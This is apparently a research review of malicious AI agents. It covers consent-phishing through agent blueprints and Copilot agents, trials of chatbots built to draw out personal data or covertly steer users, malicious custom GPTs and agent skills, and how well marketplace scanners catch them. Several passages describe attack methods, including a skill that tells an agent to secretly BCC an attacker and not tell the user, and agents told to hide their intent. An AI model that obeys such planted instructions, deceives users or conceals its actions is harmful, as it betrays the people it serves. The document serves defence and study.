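Proofpoint warned Microsoft before publishing its findings. Antipov mentions no fix, but says Microsoft planned to let ordinary Entra users create blueprints by default from November 2026. An attacker with their own tenant can already create a blueprint, so the new default is probably more useful to an insider or someone with a stolen employee account, as in the internal version of CoPhish.

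Most of this is allowed by design, since companies are supposed to be able to accept blueprints from outside. The invisible permissions are harder to defend as a feature, because an administrator can't judge an account without knowing what it is allowed to do.

A blueprint from an honest publisher can also be dangerous. Datadog Security Labs' *Entra Agent ID* (June 2026) explains that anyone who adds a login credential to a blueprint can use every agent account made from it, in every company that accepted it. The publisher manages those credentials, so Datadog's advice to defenders notes that a customer can't prevent a break-in at the publisher by restricting its own administrators.

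### Can allowed behaviour be a vulnerability?

Security researchers and vendors were arguing about the abuse of permitted features before most of these cases. At the Black Hat security conference in August 2024, Michael Bargury, a Zenity co-founder and former Microsoft security architect, demonstrated five ways attackers could manipulate Microsoft's Copilot. Fortune (2024) noted that all five used Copilot as its designers intended, by asking it to retrieve data from the user's own workspace.

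How a vendor classifies a problem affects who has to fix it. If Google accepts that something is a vulnerability, it can repair its servers and protect every customer at once, even those who never heard of the problem. If Microsoft says that a risk depends on how customers configure their tenants, each customer has to learn about the risk and change a setting.

Vendors can reasonably argue against using the word "vulnerability" too freely. CoPhish works only if a person agrees to a request they should have refused, and no vendor can guarantee that nobody will be fooled. Email also delivers fraudulent messages, yet nobody calls email itself a vulnerability. Microsoft let customers set a stricter consent policy than its default, which could have kept a company's ordinary employees from approving the request. Forcing the strictest policy on everyone would block honest programs that some customers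 depend on.

The other argument is that an insider could do the same harm without an agent. An employee who can read a mailbox can forward its contents by hand, and someone who can edit a company's chatbot can already make it ask for passwords. On this view, the agent adds convenience, and the real problem is the access people already had.

Researchers reply that the agent increases the harm that can follow from one mistake. A single consent in BluePhishing can lead to 250 accounts. Zenity Labs argues that its forged agent was dangerous because it could search email, files and chat together and pick out what mattered. A patient intruder could run the same searches, so the agent saves only time and effort, but it saves a lot if the intruder would otherwise need weeks to learn how the company works.

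The researchers also stress persistence. A phishing victim may close the page a minute later, but the agent from AgentForger kept running on its schedule and accepting new tasks. Older attacks can persist too, for example through a hidden rule that forwards a victim's email, but that rule can't take on a new task, such as searching the company's files the following week.

The researchers' best reply to the argument about configuration is that the attacks relied on people's trust in someone other than the attacker. The CoPhish agent appeared at Microsoft's address, where only Microsoft decides what builders may publish. The victim's company couldn't review the agent or edit its login button, because the agent was in the attacker's tenant. The company's consent policy could limit the damage, but not remove the page. AgentForger relied on trust in a coworker, writing to colleagues from an employee's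 own Teams account.

The insider argument is also weaker than it seems, because several of these attackers weren't insiders, and the insiders gained additional access.

| Case | Attacker's access at the start | Access gained | What the victim agreed to |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Psychology" GPT | An ordinary ChatGPT subscription | Users' private messages | A request to contact an outside service |
| CoPhish, from outside | None in the victim's company | Whatever an administrator approved | A Microsoft consent screen |
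| BluePhishing | None in the victim's company | Up to 250 agent accounts | A Microsoft consent screen |
| AgentForger | None in the victim's company | Services that an employee had connected | Nothing beyond clicking a link |
| Google's service-account setting | Editing rights for one agent's outside links | Access across the project | Nothing |
| Rogue Agent | Editing rights for one agent | Every agent in the project with custom code | Nothing |

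Vendors seem to have responded differently depending on whether the victim had agreed to something. OpenAI and Google treated the problem as a defect and fixed it when nobody had agreed to anything. When someone had clicked to agree on a genuine prompt, OpenAI removed individual GPTs and Microsoft changed what employees could consent to, but both kept the underlying features. Six cases chosen by researchers are too few to establish a rule, but Google's fix shows that a vendor will sometimes treat a permitted configuration as a vulnerability if it gives builders unintended rights.

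User consent is a sensible boundary only if the prompt tells people what they are agreeing to. The "Psychology" GPT's users could at least have opened the request and read what it would send. Someone who approved a BluePhishing blueprint had no similar way to learn what 250 future accounts would do, and even afterwards Entra didn't show all of their permissions. A single click is weak grounds for treating that consent as the customer's own decision.

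A vendor can act against an attack like CoPhish without first settling whether it is a vulnerability. In 2025, Microsoft changed its default consent policy, which protected customers who had never touched the setting. Customers who needed the old behaviour could still choose a looser policy. Changing a default reaches nearly as many companies as a software fix and leaves them more freedom.

### Which of these attacks have criminals used?

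Consent phishing with ordinary apps is an established crime. Proofpoint has seen email campaigns, some run with ready-made phishing kits, that impersonated more than 50 applications. It saw fewer of these applications, and less activity after the initial deception, in its data from cloud accounts. In mid-2025, Microsoft changed its default settings, including by requiring an administrator's consent for access by outside apps. Proofpoint expected these changes to hinder the attackers. Datadog Security Labs cites an early report by Amnesty International of attackers who used malicious apps to take control of people's email.

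The agent versions of these attacks are demonstrations. Antebi and colleagues built their own GPTs, and Datadog Security Labs built its own CoPhish agent. TechRadar's *Experts warn ChatGPT's Workspace Agent Builder can be hijacked* reports that nobody had detected abuse of AgentForger. Google said it knew of no customers compromised through Rogue Agent, according to PointGuard AI's *One Permission Turns Google Dialogflow CX Into a Rogue Agent*. Antipov reports no evidence that anyone has used BluePhishing in a real attack.

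Two headlines have made researchers' tests look like attacks already under way. SC Media's *Microsoft Copilot Studio agents exploited in new phishing campaign* called a test by researchers a campaign. Fadilpašić (2026), in *New 'BluePhishing' scam sees criminals spoof AI agents*, attributed Proofpoint's experiment to criminals a day after eSecurity Planet's *BluePhishing* (2026) had correctly called it a demonstration.

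The lack of known attacks is also stronger evidence that none happened in some cases than in others. Entra records when someone consents to a program, so a company that suspects CoPhish can look for that record. With Rogue Agent, Google's logs didn't record the change to the shared environment, and customers couldn't inspect that environment themselves. An attacker who used the flaw before June 2026 might have left very little evidence.

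## Can users tell that an agent was built to work against them?

Antebi and colleagues expected people to trust their "Psychology" GPT but never tested it on users. *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of chatbots instructed to collect personal data. These chatbots collected far more of it than an ordinary chatbot did, and whether people became suspicious depended largely on how the chatbot asked.

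### Twelve chatbots and 502 people

The researchers wrote four sets of instructions and combined each with three open models (which anybody can download), making 12 chatbots. The benign version simply chatted. The direct version openly asked for personal data throughout the conversation. The user-benefit version answered the user's question before asking for data. The reciprocal version did the same but also offered sympathy, told short stories about other people's experiences and promised confidentiality.

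Zhan and colleagues recruited participants through Prolific, a website for paid research, and randomly assigned each to one chatbot. After the researchers removed people who failed attention checks or barely chatted, 502 remained, with 40 to 45 per chatbot. Participants knew only that the study was about their experience talking to a chatbot, and they could pick any topic. Afterwards they answered questions about trust and privacy. The researchers then explained the real purpose and let anyone withdraw themselves and their data without penalty.

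To measure disclosure, the researchers used a language model that searches text for 103 categories of personal information, from age to credit card numbers. Each conversation's score was the number of items the model found. One researcher coded 60 conversations by hand and largely agreed with the model. In this score, a hobby counts as much as a credit card number, and a false answer counts as much as a true one.

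To find out who had lied, the researchers compared some answers with details participants had already given Prolific. Of the people who admitted giving false data, they could check 41, and 40 had lied.

| Version | Personal data disclosed | Perceived privacy risk | Confirmed false answers (40 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | Least, usually close to none | Low | 3 |
| Direct | Most | High | 16 |
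| User-benefit | Most, with no significant difference from direct | High | 17 |
| Reciprocal | In between | Low | 4 |

The benign chatbots rarely asked for personal data, so their users had little reason to lie. But the reciprocal chatbots asked for it about as often as the other malicious ones, and few of their users were caught lying. Participants also trusted the reciprocal chatbots about as much as the benign ones, with no significant difference.

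People expressed discomfort in 33.6% of conversations with the direct chatbots and 19% of those with the user-benefit ones. "I felt like I was being interrogated," one wrote. Others said the questions were irrelevant or came too abruptly, as when a chatbot discussing someone's siblings asked for contact details. Nobody reported discomfort with the reciprocal version, although a few people found its stories about others inauthentic.

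### Why less data can be worth more

The paper's abstract calls the reciprocal approach the most effective, even though the direct and user-benefit versions collected more data. Zhan and colleagues are judging the approaches by more than quantity, and later describe the reciprocal chatbots as getting "less but more truthful data". Someone who wants to use stolen data needs it to be true, and a user who suspects nothing is less likely to report the agent.

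This is a reasonable way to judge an attack, but the paper doesn't report how many true items each version collected. Suppose a direct chatbot gets ten details from each user, some of them false, and a reciprocal one gets six that are all true. The reciprocal chatbot has collected more true data if half of the ten are false, but the direct one has collected more if only a quarter are. The trial shows clearly that the reciprocal version aroused less suspicion, but not that it would give a thief more usable data.

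More than 90% of people facing a malicious chatbot disclosed personal data, against 24% of people given a form, but this comparison in the paper also needs some care. The first figure comes from the two most successful groups, which both used the largest model: 39 of 40 people disclosed something to the user-benefit chatbot, and 40 of 43 to the reciprocal one. The 50 people given the form were recruited separately. They were promised a more personal chat in return for optional details, and could skip the form with one click. Twelve filled in at least part of it, and four of those gave false information.

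A chatbot can ask again after a refusal, and it asks people who are already talking about their lives. One participant who wanted honeymoon advice ended up revealing that the couple had met at 16 and that a parent opposed the marriage. The most revealing voluntary comment on the form was about loving one's family and enjoying books. So conversation probably draws out more than a form, but the 90% figure isn't an estimate for malicious chatbots in general. The comparison with the benign chatbots is stronger evidence because the researchers assigned people to those groups at random.

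### Newer models, and agents with tools

The three models in the trial date from 2024 or earlier and are much weaker than current ones. The largest model collected the most data. Its users were more likely to say that it asked for too much, but they didn't consider it riskier or trust it less. This gives some reason to expect stronger models to collect more data without losing users' trust. However, each person had only one session, so the trial can't show whether people grow warier over time.

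Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Power of Words*, ran a similar study in China in November 2024, with 84 people and a chatbot based on GPT-4o. The chatbot obtained a particular kind of information in 61.7% of conversations when it used manipulative strategies, compared with 20.2% when it pursued the same goal without them. Users generally didn't detect the manipulation and rated the chatbot as more empathetic and trustworthy. The researchers didn't check whether the answers were true.

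Trials with 2026 models have tested persuasion instead. In one, reported in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), people asked for advice from an agent that was secretly steering them towards something harmful, such as risky decisions with their money. The beliefs of the 250 people who got no warning moved an average of 15.3 points towards the agent's goal on a 100-point scale. They rated how good the agent's intentions were at an average of 5.0 out of 7, so on the whole they thought it meant well.

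Shoppers were no better at noticing. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people choose an e-book from a catalogue in which a random fifth of the titles were sponsored. With an ordinary search page, 22.4% chose a sponsored book. With an agent instructed to push those books, running on one of five leading models, 61.2% did, and only 22.3% of the shoppers using it noticed any steering. Telling the agent to hide its intent reduced both the share who chose a sponsored book, to 40.7%, and the share who noticed steering, to 14.6%. As in the trial by Zhan and colleagues, the builder has to choose between getting more out of users and being harder to notice.

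People may also overestimate how well they could have spotted the deception. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), a small study of romance scams, found that participants trusted an AI partner posing as a human more than a real human who followed the same instructions. Once they knew that one partner was an AI, 20 of 22 correctly identified it, but during the study they had had only brief doubts.

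Agents with tools can deceive people without saying anything suspicious. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 people tasks such as booking travel, answering email and choosing a job candidate with an agent's help. The researchers attacked ordinary agents rather than building malicious ones, but users often couldn't have seen the difference. In the travel task, they changed the description of one of the agent's tools to make the agent inflate a competitor's price. A malicious builder could do the same. Participants shown a general disclaimer at the start noticed something odd, or weren't sure, in only 8.6% of cases across all the tasks. Technical professionals did slightly worse than other people. The paper gives inconsistent group sizes, so its percentages should be treated as approximate.

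### What the screen tells the user

Users have little reliable information for judging an agent before they trust it. The agent's builder writes its description, and the publisher's name may belong to an honest employee, as with AgentForger. Even a genuine consent prompt can help an attacker, as with CoPhish.

Participants in the trial by Zhan and colleagues never saw a consent prompt, because the researchers ran the chatbots themselves and could read every conversation. The builder of a custom GPT would have to send the data to an outside server, as "Psychology" did. Some people would presumably refuse when ChatGPT asked for permission, but the trial couldn't measure how many.

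Privacy policies usually fail to explain clearly what data custom GPTs send to outside services. *An In-Depth Investigation of Data Collection in LLM App Ecosystems* (Wu, Jaff and colleagues, 2024) examined 119,274 custom GPTs collected in May 2024 and their 4,592 Actions, the links through which custom GPTs send this data. It used a language model to compare the data each Action requested with the Action's privacy policy, and found that only 5.8% of Actions clearly disclosed their data collection.

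That figure is generous because the detailed results count vague statements as disclosure, including those of an Action that requested 20 types of data and described none of them clearly. But the figure could also be somewhat too low. A manual check of a sample found that about 13% of the failures the model reported were mistakes, and one such mistake is enough to disqualify an Action. Nearly half of the Actions disclosed more than half of what they collected.

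Many users would never have found the Actions' privacy policies, because ChatGPT didn't show which Actions a GPT contained, and OpenAI required a policy for each Action but not for the GPT as a whole. One recipe GPT included an advertising Action that collected the user's entire request, including health details. Among the policies that several Actions shared, 27% were empty and 3.8% were single-pixel images for tracking visitors.

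Most of the builders were probably careless rather than malicious. Some had apparently left in example Actions from OpenAI's building page without realising it. But if about 94% of Actions leave something out of their notices, users can't learn much from an omission, so the notices are nearly useless for spotting a malicious agent.

### Do warnings and labels help?

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required providers to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI system. A week before the rule took effect, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested such a label on 1,500 British adults in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026). Everyone talked to the same chatbot, which ran on a GPT-5.6 model and argued for a government policy on behalf of a campaign. One group saw no label, another saw a prominent "AI-generated" label, and a third saw that label along with the chatbot's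 purpose and its actual instructions, including the one to conceal its goal.

The table sets their results beside those of the other trials that tested warnings.

| Trial | Warning | Result without it | Result with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | "AI-generated" label | Attitudes moved 12.6 points | 13.1 points |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | The same label, plus purpose and instructions | Attitudes moved 12.6 points | 6.3 points |
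| Salvi and colleagues | "Sponsored" labels and an advance warning | 61.2% chose a sponsored book | 55.5%, not a significant change |
| Smith and colleagues | Notes during the chat on the agent's tactics and hidden aim | Beliefs moved 15.3 points | 3.3 points |
| Li and colleagues | An alert that interrupts the task | 8.6% noticed a problem (disclaimer only) | 25.0% |

The AI label failed because people already knew they were talking to a chatbot. At least 98% of every group realised this, including the group without a label. The "Sponsored" labels did add new information, but many shoppers don't seem to have connected it with the agent's advice. Even with these labels on the screen, shoppers scored only 35.1% on average when asked which books the agent had promoted.

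Telling people what the agent was trying to do worked much better, but a malicious builder would withhold that information. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr could quote the chatbot's instructions because they had written them, and they acknowledge that a real disclosure would depend on what the operator reports. They argue that such disclosures should be binding and open to audit.

Smith and colleagues had their agent plan each reply before writing it, and took the notes for users from that plan. They had first tried using a language model to identify manipulative tactics from the conversation alone, as a platform would have to. Two people who labelled the same 100 replies agreed only moderately, and the model's labels hardly matched either person's. The 78% reduction in belief change therefore shows what accurate warnings could do, but the researchers had no way to produce such warnings for an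 uncooperative agent.

A platform could show users the instructions that builders give their agents. That might expose a crude malicious agent, but the harmful configurations that Nöther and colleagues found mostly looked benign to a model judging them. An office worker who wants an email summary is unlikely to check the instructions more closely than the model did.

Interrupting people helped most when they could easily check the agent's work. In the study by Li and colleagues, the alert raised the share who noticed a problem from 9.8% to 50% with web search, but only from 9.3% to 15% with email. Every group got some warning, so the study didn't measure whether the initial disclaimer had any effect. Some participants who missed the attack said they felt safer because they took the warnings as a sign that somebody was watching over the system.

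None of these trials put the same warnings on an honest agent, so they don't show how often a warning would scare people away from a useful one. They also didn't test the approval cards that ChatGPT shows before an action. The closest thing they tested was a mid-task alert, and three-quarters of the people who got it still noticed nothing wrong.

Another kind of warning is based on what the user types rather than on the agent's purpose. In *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (2026), students used a copy of ChatGPT with a panel that appeared when they were about to disclose sensitive information. They disclosed less of it than students without the panel. The warning works the same way whether the builder is honest or malicious, and a platform could add it without the builder's help. It would have been useful against the chatbots that Zhan and colleagues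 built, but it can't protect data in an inbox that an agent can already access, because the user never types that data.

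## How common are malicious agents in public marketplaces, and can review catch them?

Users can rarely tell a malicious agent from an honest one, so their safety depends heavily on whether anyone checks agents and skills before they are released. Researchers who search whole marketplaces mostly find that well under 1% of the items are malicious. Automated review can find many of these, but they are so rare that most of the items it flags are honest.

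### OpenAI's store in 2024

The best count of harmful custom GPTs, now two years old, is 2,051 out of 755,297, or about 0.27%. Shen and colleagues collected the data from March to October 2024 by searching OpenAI's public store every two weeks for the 10,000 most common English words. A language model scored each GPT's name, description and suggested questions against OpenAI's rules and flagged 3,166 likely violations. Two researchers then checked these by hand and counted only the ones they both judged to break the rules.

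These GPTs offered forbidden help more or less openly. The largest groups were illegal activity (710), fraud (544) and economic harm such as gambling (338). The most popular one had about 300,000 interactions and was advertised as a way to make machine-written text pass as human. People who open such a GPT usually know what it is for, so the victim is someone else, such as a teacher marking a machine-written essay. Under Tao and colleagues' scheme, both the builder and the user are malicious.

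Many of these GPTs didn't work very well. When the researchers asked 1,314 of them the suggested questions, the ones that used no tools answered 77% of the questions about illegal activity, 59% of those about fraud and 46% of those involving hate speech.

In a separate search, the researchers looked for GPTs that hid their purpose. They checked the 26,275 web domains that appeared in the store's data against VirusTotal, which combines the verdicts of dozens of security companies. They called a domain malicious if at least four companies did. Fifty domains met this test, mostly for phishing or malware, and 446 GPTs displayed one of them. One builder had made 80 GPTs for jobs such as coding and logo design, all with a suspected malware site next to the builder's name. People had used these GPTs 139,435 times.

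The 446 GPTs are closer to malicious agent design than the 2,051 are, because they endanger their own users through a link. The count doesn't show whether the GPTs did anything harmful in conversation, or how many people clicked the link.

Shen and colleagues acknowledge that neither search could find a GPT like "Psychology" if its description was innocent and it displayed no malicious domain. Their figures are therefore of very little use for estimating how many GPTs were secretly leaking data.

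The researchers reported 1,804 GPTs to OpenAI on 11 September 2024, and OpenAI had removed 1,316 of them by 25 September. OpenAI evidently agreed with most of their judgements. It already had automated checks, human reviewers and a way for users to report GPTs, yet many of the reported GPTs had been in the store for months. Five builders put up a new version after OpenAI removed the old one.

OpenAI is replacing custom GPTs with plugins, which contain skills, so studies of skills are a better guide to what its reviewers will face next than studies of custom GPTs.

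### From 98,380 skills to 157

In January 2026, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, collected 98,380 skills from two community registries. These registries mainly list skills that their authors keep on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The researchers narrowed the collection down in three stages:

| Stage | Skills left | Share of all skills |
|---|---|---|
| Collected | 98,380 | 100% |
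| Matched a suspicious pattern | 4,287 | 4.4% |
| Did something suspicious when run | 762 | 0.8% |
| Confirmed as malicious by two researchers | 157 | 0.16% |

The first stage searched each skill's files for 14 patterns, such as code that reads passwords or sends data to an outside server. A language model also checked the written instructions for attempts to override the user. The researchers then ran all 4,287 candidates in isolated environments for up to 60 seconds each, with fake passwords and keys as bait, and recorded what the skills did. Two researchers separately examined the 762 that did something suspicious. They ruled out 605, most of which were legitimate tools for jobs like security testing or managing passwords.

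A single actor published 85 of the 157 skills (54%), using one template to impersonate 85 different brands. Counting skills therefore exaggerates the number of attackers, and the other 72 skills may better show how varied the attacks were.

Most of the 157 skills were ordinary malware that arrived by a permitted route. Of these skills, 110 had the computer download and run outside code but did not try to override the agent's existing instructions. The aim was usually to steal passwords and keys. The registry lets anyone publish, and the agent lets a skill run scripts, but the same malware could have been sent as an email attachment.

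Another 16 skills relied on overriding the agent's instructions without downloading code, and eight did both. One email skill contained instructions for the agent to add the attacker as a hidden recipient on messages to several people and not to mention it. This skill closely resembles the leaking summariser, and it came from a real registry. It needs no malicious program, so antivirus software has nothing to recognise.

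### How complete is the count?

Liu and colleagues call 157 a lower bound, and the true number could be much higher. They read the code of a sample of 413 of the 4,130 unconfirmed candidates and judged 93% of the sample to be dormant malware, which activates only under some condition that hadn't occurred during the 60-second run.

If that sample is representative, the registries contained about 3,850 more malicious skills, and the true share was about 4% instead of 0.16%. The first stage, pattern matching, is wrong 96% of the time if only the 157 count as malicious, but right about 95% of the time if the dormant cases count too. The difference depends almost entirely on how two people interpreted code that did nothing harmful while they watched it.

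Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Context Matters*, give a reason to doubt the higher number. They took skills that two detectors had both flagged and compared each one with the software project it belonged to. A skill that handles passwords, for example, looks less alarming inside a password manager. Only 15 of the 2,887 flagged cases (0.52%) still looked suspicious. That percentage is of the flagged sample, though the paper's abstract might suggest it is of all skills. Two people also inspected 18 of the flagged projects and found all of them benign.

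Their method has a weakness too, because an attacker can write a convincing project around a malicious skill. Two people reading 18 projects could also miss well-hidden code. Many of the "dormant" skills are probably harmless, but neither study establishes how many.

### Was a fifth of ClawHub malicious?

Much higher figures have circulated for ClawHub, the public registry of skills for the OpenClaw assistant. In February 2026, the security firm Koi Security disclosed a campaign there that it called ClawHavoc. Attackers had uploaded skills that posed as useful tools but installed ordinary malware to steal passwords, keys and cryptocurrency wallets. According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026), investigators traced at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts, one of which had published 677. An attacker needed only a file of instructions and an account more than a week old to publish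 a skill.

*SkillGate* (2026) puts the 1,184 at roughly 20% of the skills listed. *SKILLLITE* (Ou, Deng and colleagues, 2026) cites a March figure from the technology company Cisco of just over 800 skills, also roughly 20%. These figures can't both describe the registry at the same time, since 1,184 is a fifth of about 5,900 skills and 800 is a fifth of 4,000.

The counts reported with a total are lower. *ASTELD* (2026) reports that Koi Security's first audit found 341 malicious skills among 2,857 (12%), and that a later scan by the security company Bitdefender found more than 824 among over 10,700 (about 8%). Even 1,184 malicious skills would be only 11% of 10,700.

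Later studies of the same registry give results from 0.16% to more than 40%. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) published the verdicts of ClawHub's own review. In *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention*, Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé (2026) ran a new detector on ClawHub and two other marketplaces and checked the results by hand. The table compares these with the earlier counts and a scanner result that Holzbauer and colleagues collected.

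| Date in 2026 | ClawHub skills examined | Result | Who or what decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 February | 2,857 | 12% malicious | Koi Security's audit |
| Soon after | Over 10,700 | About 8% malicious | Bitdefender's scan |
| About March | 14,244 | 42% flagged | OpenClaw's scanner |
| 31 May | 67,453 | 0.3% malicious, 37.8% suspicious | ClawHub's automated review |
| By June | 30,228 | 0.16% malicious | Two researchers, after an automated detector |

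Much of the disagreement is about definitions. ClawHub uses "suspicious" to mean that someone should look at a skill before trusting it. A skill for controlling a Roku television, published by a known OpenClaw maintainer, got this label because its description didn't fully disclose how it could receive commands. Counting suspicious skills as malicious makes more than a third of ClawHub look dangerous.

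The date of a count also affects the result. The first counts were made at the height of a campaign, when the registry was small and did little checking. By the end of May the registry was many times larger, scanned uploads, and had been removing malicious skills. The 206 skills it then judged malicious were 0.3% of the total.

Studies also differ in how they count copies. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) reports 76 malicious skills that the security firm Snyk confirmed by hand in a historical snapshot of ClawHub. Snyk counted a skill again each time somebody republished it under a new name or account, so the 76 could overstate the number of distinct attacks. It could also understate the number of malicious skills, because Snyk hadn't had time to review everything its detectors flagged.

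Finally, ClawHub is an unusual registry. Holzbauer and colleagues found scripts in 44% of its skills, compared with 12% to 16% elsewhere. More scripts mean more places to put malware and more code for scanners to flag. If a fifth of ClawHub's skills were ever malicious, that figure applies to one registry for a short time.

### Are malicious skills becoming more common?

The security company ESET published a broader count in July. Palmer (2026), in *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tools*, reports that ESET examined 900,000 skills in public repositories. Over the first half of 2026, the number it considered suspicious grew from around 10,000 to over 25,000, and the number it blocked as malicious grew from about 600 to over 3,000.

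The later number is about 0.3% of 900,000, close to ClawHub's own figure for May. It includes both tools that their developers openly offer to attackers and tools meant to trick ordinary users, two groups that Shen and colleagues separated.

Malicious skills increased fivefold, but the total number of skills may have grown faster. Liu and colleagues found 12.6 times as many skills in their registries later in 2026 as in January. If ESET's repositories grew at a similar rate, the malicious share fell. There are still more malicious skills for people to install by mistake and for reviewers to find.

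### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a marketplace has 100,000 items and 160 of them are malicious, which is about the rate that Liu and colleagues confirmed. Its scanner catches 95% of malicious items and wrongly flags only 1% of honest ones. It will raise:

- 160 × 0.95 = 152 true alarms
- 99,840 × 0.01 ≈ 998 false alarms

Only about 13% of the 1,150 alarms are correct, even though the scanner rarely misclassifies an item. There are so many benign items that 1% of them outnumber all the malicious ones.

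How much the false alarms matter depends on what the marketplace does with flagged items. If it blocks them all automatically, it turns away 998 honest authors to stop 152 malicious items. If it sends them to a person instead, the scanner has cut the number of items to review from 100,000 to 1,150. At ten minutes each, those take about 190 hours, which is manageable for a large company. The scanner still misses eight malicious items.

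Real scanners do much worse than this imaginary one. Ou and colleagues tested several on 299 harmless skills and the 157 that Liu and colleagues had confirmed as malicious. The last column below applies the scanners' results to the marketplace of 100,000.

| Scanner | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills wrongly flagged | Share of alarms that would be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco, patterns only | 7.2% | 4.4% | 0.3% |
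| Cisco, with a language model | 81.5% | 26.4% | 0.5% |
| NVIDIA SkillSpector, patterns only | 15.9% | 13.7% | 0.2% |
| NVIDIA SkillSpector, with a language model | 20.9% | 20.7% | 0.2% |
| Tencent AI-Infra-Guard | 87.3% | 16.7% | 0.8% |
| SKILLLITE | 73.7% | 4.8% | 2.4% |

SKILLLITE, the researchers' own system, first collects suspicious passages from all of a skill's files, then asks a language model whether the skill's stated purpose explains them. It raised far fewer false alarms than the other scanners that caught most of the malicious skills, but in this marketplace it would still raise about 4,800 false alarms to find 118 malicious skills.

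This test used small language models, mostly one that can run on a company's own computers, so a marketplace with a leading model might do better. Results also depend heavily on the test set. Cisco's pattern scanner caught 71% of the malicious skills in another test set, ten times its rate on the real ones here, so buyers have reason to ask vendors what their scanners were tested on.

### Does running a skill make review 90 times better?

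Liu and colleagues compare their method, which runs each skill as well as examining its files, with static checks, which only examine the files. They report a precision (the share of alarms that are right) of at most 1.1% for the strongest static scanner they tried and 99.6% for their own method.

The two figures come from collections with very different shares of malicious skills. The 1.1% comes from a real collection in which nearly every skill was harmless, and it is generous because it is based on the assumption that the scanner found every malicious one. The 99.6% comes from a test with 150 malicious skills and 150 harmless ones. If the method caught nearly all the malicious skills in that test, a precision of 99.6% means it wrongly flagged about 0.4% of the harmless ones. At that error rate, it would raise about 400 false alarms in the marketplace of 100,000, and only about 29% of its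 alarms would be correct.

The test was also easy because it included few hard cases, malicious or harmless. The researchers drew the malicious skills from the 157 that their method had already confirmed, and the harmless ones from skills that had passed its first stage.

Running the skills clearly helped, since it cut the candidates from 4,287 to 762. The best evidence that the final 157 were malicious is that the registries removed all of them after their own checks.

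### What each kind of review can find

A reviewer who reads an agent's configuration can see things that its users can't. Antebi and colleagues gave ChatGPT the instructions, files and outside links of their malicious GPTs and asked whether anything was wrong. It identified the attack every time. When it saw only the conversations, it had missed the theft of information, but the configuration also contained the address that received the users' messages.

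This was a promising result in early 2024, but the researchers describe no test on honest GPTs. A check that labeled every GPT malicious would have scored just as well. Seven successes out of seven are also compatible with a true detection rate as low as 65%. Their GPTs had plainly harmful configurations, whereas most of the ones that Nöther and colleagues found looked benign to a model.

A model that reads a whole skill can miss malicious instructions it would catch in selected passages, apparently because a few harmful lines are easy to overlook among pages of ordinary instructions. Etteib and colleagues used a small language model to find the five passages in each skill that most drew its attention as instructions, and had a stronger model judge only those. They scanned 134,934 skills this way for an estimated $34. They also had the stronger model read each skill in full. Together, the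 two methods led the researchers to 131 skills that they confirmed as malicious. The selective method caught 109 of these and the full reading caught 81. The difference was greatest for the 82 skills that disguised their purpose, of which the selective method caught 68 and the full reading 37.

These numbers leave out anything that both methods missed. In a laboratory test where the researchers knew which skills were malicious, the selective method caught only 11 of 21. The researchers had set this method to avoid false alarms because people would have to check each one.

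Pattern matching is fast and good at recognising known malware. Of the 206 skills that ClawHub judged malicious, VirusTotal had flagged 150. SkillSpector, which reads a skill's instructions and looks for risky capabilities, had flagged 14 of them, but it had flagged three-quarters of the skills that ClawHub called suspicious. No scanner had flagged the remaining 50 of the 206, which ClawHub judged malicious based on other information, such as where they came from.

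A marketplace can't treat agreement between scanners as proof. At least one of ClawHub's three scanners flagged 53% of skills, but all three flagged only 0.7%. ClawHub would miss most of the malicious skills if it acted only when all three agreed, but acting on every flag would block about half its catalogue.

Koc and colleagues warn against treating these verdicts as the truth. A language model, GPT-5.5 in nearly every case, produced them using the scanners' findings as input. VirusTotal may look good partly because the model relied on its findings. Several of the researchers also work for NVIDIA, which makes SkillSpector, or for the foundation behind OpenClaw.

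Running a skill in isolation provides direct evidence, such as a fake password arriving at an outside server. It also takes little enough computing that Liu and colleagues processed their whole collection in about 72 hours on one powerful server. But a short run shows only what happens under the conditions of the test. Testing a company agent this way would also be harder, because it may do nothing of interest until it has a mailbox to read and coworkers to write to. Reviewers would need simulated services like those in DTap.

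Human review is usually the last step, and it is less reliable than it sounds. Two reviewers, each with years of experience in computer security, checked 359 flagged skills for Etteib and colleagues and couldn't agree about 121 of them, a third of the total. They classed another 80 as tools that both security testers and attackers can use, 131 as malicious, and 27 as clear false alarms.

The paper's 83% precision is based on only those last two groups. If only the 131 count as correct alarms out of all 359, the precision is 36%. A marketplace would have to decide what to do about the other skills, and its rules on security tools would settle many of those cases better than another scan would.

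Reviewers seem to agree more when they can see what a skill did. Liu and colleagues' two reviewers had recordings of each skill's behaviour and agreed 94.5% of the time. The comparison is rough because the two studies covered different skills, but it suggests that a marketplace should run a doubtful item before asking people to judge it.

A marketplace can also lower the cost of review by ordering its checks. It can match patterns and read instructions for every submission, run only those that raise questions, and send human reviewers the ones that remain unresolved. Submissions that pass the early checks never reach the later ones, so the marketplace should also run and inspect a random sample of them. Without that sample, it can't estimate how many malicious submissions it is missing.

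Even with all these checks, authors would adapt to whatever reviewers look for, so a scanner that was accurate in last year's test may not stay accurate. Reviewers who examine one skill at a time would also miss harm that arises only when an agent combines several skills that are harmless on their own.

### What happens after approval?

A reviewer approves only the current version of an item. The author can edit it later, and a marketplace that doesn't repeat its review will keep showing the old result. The same problem arises with an agent whose builder can keep changing the version that colleagues open through a link.

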